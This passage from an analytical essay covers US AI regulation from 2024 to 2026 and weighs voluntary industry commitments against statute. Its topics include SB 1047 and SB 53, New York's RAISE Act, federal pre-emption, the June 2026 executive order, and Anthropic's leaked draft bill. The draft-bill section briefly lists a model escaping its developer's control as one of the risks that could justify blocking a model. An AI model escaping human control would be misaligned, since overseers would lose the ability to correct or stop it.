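Anthropic's influence on the bill is unusually clear, because Wiener said publicly that he had accepted a number of the company's amendments, though not all of them. The changes also removed criminal penalties for developers who lied to the state about their safety plans. Although Anthropic had obtained most of what it wanted, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then stopped well short of endorsing the bill. He wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain.

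OpenAI opposed even the amended bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that Congress should regulate frontier AI because it affected national security, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that leaving would not help, since the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. He added that OpenAI had not criticized any of the bill's provisions, and that the bill asked laboratories to do safety testing they had already promised to do. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill.

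Kwon had a fair point that national security is a federal responsibility. But Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill, so leaving the issue to federal law would in practice have meant no law that year.

Google and Meta also wrote to oppose the bill. Meta's main concern was open models, because a developer cannot control what other people do with a model after publishing its weights. Wiener had partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to models the developer still controlled. The August version also made anyone who spent at least $10 million modifying a large model responsible for the modified version.

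The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also opposed the bill, arguing that it would harm academic research and open models. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, when a small model used in a risky setting might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

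### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and other experts for advice. In their final report, in June 2025, they favoured transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener wrote much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing the old one.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
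| Main duties fall on | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write one, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish one and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
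| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Under the earlier bill, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been around $10 million even for a cheap frontier model. The larger difference is that SB 53 requires a developer to say how it manages catastrophic risk and penalizes it for failing to do what it said, but doesn't require its models to meet any particular safety standard. A company can still weaken its plan, as Google did with its principles, but it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

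Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, saying the bill would formalize practices the leading developers already followed. The endorsement therefore required little of Anthropic, but it had practical value because the law would stop competitors from dropping those practices to save money. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed Europe's code of practice or an agreement with federal testers. The final law includes a narrower version of this idea, allowing the state's emergency office to accept a federal standard for incident reports.

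TechNet, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, objected that the bill singled out large developers when smaller ones could also build dangerous models. Some in the industry had made the opposite complaint about SB 1047, saying it would crush small developers. Both complaints can be sincere, but a legislator who tries to satisfy both has few options. Before the final vote, Wiener also removed a requirement for outside audits. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step.

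New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original text barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. Her version lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic praised the result and called for a federal law.

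Some people in the industry spent money to oppose further state laws of this kind. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The fund announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Because these contributions were so large, they are better evidence of what each side wanted than any letter.

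### Attempts to override state laws

Companies that disliked state rules could ask Congress to override them all at once, which is called pre-emption. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. Amodei publicly opposed the ban as too blunt, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried again that autumn and failed.

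On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to discourage state regulation. In it, he directed his advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal framework that would pre-empt state laws (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2025). Many in Congress, including Republicans, had opposed an earlier draft. Trump also directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 2026. Another law firm, Jenner & Block, expected the list to include California's (*Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*).

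An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's remained in force. The bipartisan draft members of Congress released in June 2026 would have pre-empted some state laws only temporarily, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. Pre-emption matters to the argument about company influence because, if Congress replaced state laws with only voluntary measures, companies would escape binding rules they had failed to stop in the states. If the replacement were an equally strong federal law, companies would have simpler rules to follow and the public would lose little.

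### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was extremely good at hacking, which pushed the administration towards some oversight. The White House invited technology executives to the signing of an order on oversight, then cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Lawfare, a legal publication, reported that the signing was stopped by calls from technology leaders, including David Sacks, who had until recently been the White House's AI adviser. One concern was that a voluntary review could turn into licensing. Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version that gave the government less early access than the 90 days in the earlier version.

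Under the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials use secret tests to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

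Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and a related model, Fable, from public use. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman began his announcement of the change with the words "Bad news". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not think this kind of government access "should become the long-term default".

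In 2023 Altman asked for an agency that could stop a dangerous model. The 2026 arrangement was similar but lacked the agency, published standards and independent audits he had proposed. His complaint is therefore consistent with his 2023 position, though it fits his 2025 testimony better.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. Adam Conner, who wrote the article for the liberal think tank, continued the argument in Lawfare in October with *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The administration had reportedly finished its framework in early August but refused to publish it, and Conner noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a company could still share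 its models with foreign governments. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, had reached the same conclusion about licensing in June, so the complaint did not come only from the president's opponents.

The phrase "de facto licensing" is accurate in that the government did decide when the public could use GPT-5.6. But the process lacked the safeguards of a real licensing system, in which applicants know what they must prove, receive reasons for a refusal and can appeal. The Center for American Progress thought that restricting Mythos might have been legitimate in itself, but objected to the secrecy and the lack of legal limits, which would let a president punish a company he disliked or favour its competitor. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's treatment as a supply chain risk.

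A few days after the signing, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) had criticized the order in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* for not being mandatory. The events of June made that criticism look dated, but it still applies to a developer that the government chooses to leave alone.

### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's outline

Amodei published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for governments and industry to work together to slow frontier AI development. Altman agreed within hours. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described such appeals as running into "political intransigence in Washington". On 29 September the leading developers signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves.

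Anthropic was showing a draft bill to a few congressional offices when Politico obtained it and published a report on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers periodically and report any such risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the findings. The bill would also pre-empt some state AI laws.

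Safety campaigners, normally Anthropic's allies, were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. The events of June support him, because the Commerce Department had withdrawn Anthropic's own models without having to show that 50 people were about to die. Anthropic was proposing to restrict a power that officials had just used against it.

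Some restriction is reasonable, since the Center for American Progress also wanted legal limits on that power and had no models to sell. The dispute is about how high to set the threshold. "Imminent" is a poor test for a model that could help someone build a weapon over several months. Payment by developers also has a bad precedent in the credit rating agencies that Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield studied in 2020.

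Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had asked what the company's published framework would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as slowing development were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, but still worried that legislators would treat a draft from the company most associated with safety as the starting point for negotiation and bargain down from it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the text.

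This was a clear case of legislative subsidy. The leak mattered because it let outsiders object while Anthropic could still revise the draft.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in public, setting out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under his proposal, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the government could block training as well as release. He wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

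The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Under these limits, a developer would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. The proposal was much closer to Altman's 2023 position than to his 2025 one.

Amodei's outline is far stricter than the October draft. Anthropic had also begun to follow parts of it, by giving METR's evaluators inside access and delaying training of its next model for at least six weeks. Those steps are evidence of sincerity because the company gave something up to take them. But an outline has no thresholds, definitions or penalties, and details of that kind made the October draft controversial. The text that Anthropic's lobbyists next give Congress will be a better test of the company's sincerity.

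### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Sacks, a venture capitalist who was still the White House's AI adviser, attacked Clark, by then Anthropic's head of policy. Clark had published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he called AI a "real and mysterious creature" and wrote that he was deeply afraid of where it was heading. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

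Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei answered at greater length a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, and that harming start-ups would make no commercial sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. Reid Hoffman, an investor and co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

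In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the journalist Albergotti (2025) drew on his long experience of corporate claims and judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their fears. Clark had been warning Congress about AI since 2018, which supports this judgment. But regulatory capture does not require bad faith, so his sincerity does not rule it out.

Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei's November outline. He argued that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but a business with many small custom models would have to pay repeatedly. A $2 million assessment, for example, would cost a developer with $10 billion in revenue 0.02% of that revenue, and a start-up with $10 million 20%.

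The argument is sound if a law applies to both companies, which depends on its threshold. SB 53 puts its main duties only on very large developers. But exemptions also have a drawback. VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

Sacks's account also doesn't fit the history of the state bills. Anthropic asked Wiener to weaken SB 1047 and hesitated to support the result, which a company trying to create a regulatory frenzy would be unlikely to do. Wiener, the experts Newsom appointed and many campaigners wanted rules even though they had no stake in Anthropic. The October draft is better evidence of capture, but of a different kind, because it was likely to limit what government could do to Anthropic rather than burden start-ups. The policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed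 worried most about this kind of capture.

Sacks had interests too. Venture capitalists profit when young companies grow quickly and cheaply, and his calls had helped delay an executive order that others in government wanted. His point about fixed costs may still be right, but legislators should weigh his advice as they would Anthropic's.

### The case for voluntary rules

Speed is the strongest argument for voluntary rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The White House obtained its first commitments less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while California's law took effect more than three years after the release. In September 2026 the companies signed their accord 17 days after Amodei's essay. But they signed quickly partly because the accord bound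 them to so little, and two months later VandeHei and Allen could find no real enforcement.

Companies also know their own technology better than legislators do. The evidence here is moderately good. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the eight companies that made audio or images averaged 84% on the commitment to label them, the highest average for any commitment. Most of them used a common technical standard, and six helped to run the coalition that wrote it. Voluntary rules seem to work well where engineers have agreed on a method and each company gains when the others adopt it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes safety advice, also scored 74%, against 41% for other companies. This is weaker evidence, because the members were the largest developers and had the most staff.

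Flexibility matters because a statute can lock in the wrong measure. SB 1047 and SB 53 both define a frontier model by the number of calculations used in training, and Newsom's objection that small models can be dangerous still applies to SB 53, which he signed. A developer can change a voluntary framework as soon as it learns something new, but it can also delete a promise, as Google's principles show.

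Amodei believes that competition can raise standards without a law, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they rejected which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This effect is plausible where workers are scarce and can see what a company does. It would do less to improve the protection of model weights, which recruits cannot inspect. The evidence for the effect is Amodei's own account, and his recent call for mandatory rules suggests he does not expect competition to be enough.

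### The case for statute

A legislature can penalize companies that breach a duty and require them to produce evidence. The low scores for protecting weights and sharing information with government suggest that legal duties would help most in these areas, because the public cannot observe that work and customers rarely reward it. It was unclear from the same study whether companies were failing to protect their weights or only failing to publish what they did. An official with legal power to ask could find out. The European Commission has had that power under the EU AI Act since August 2026.

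Companies themselves are most persuaded by the argument that a law puts competitors on equal terms. Microsoft made this argument about facial recognition in 2018, and Amodei makes it about frontier models now. If one developer waits three months before using a new model in its research and its competitor does not, the careful company falls behind and the world is little safer. Companies also act unevenly on identical promises, with scores on the White House commitments ranging from 13% to 83%. Some of that spread is reasonable, since Apple had signed only months before the cut-off, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that several commitments made little sense for companies that mostly did not develop models.

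Government rules do not always outlast voluntary promises. The 2023 commitments outlived President Biden's executive order on AI. A statute is harder to undo, but Congress could still pre-empt California's. In 2026, it is more useful to compare statutes with presidential discretion. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would restrain officials as well as companies. Under such a law, Anthropic and OpenAI would have known in June what they had to prove.

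This evidence doesn't settle which approach makes AI safer. Wang and colleagues noted that both are too new for anyone to have measured their effects properly, and SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months by December 2026. Congress may soon have to choose anyway. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined the calls for a bill. A bill would still need the signature of the president, who has dismissed such calls, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
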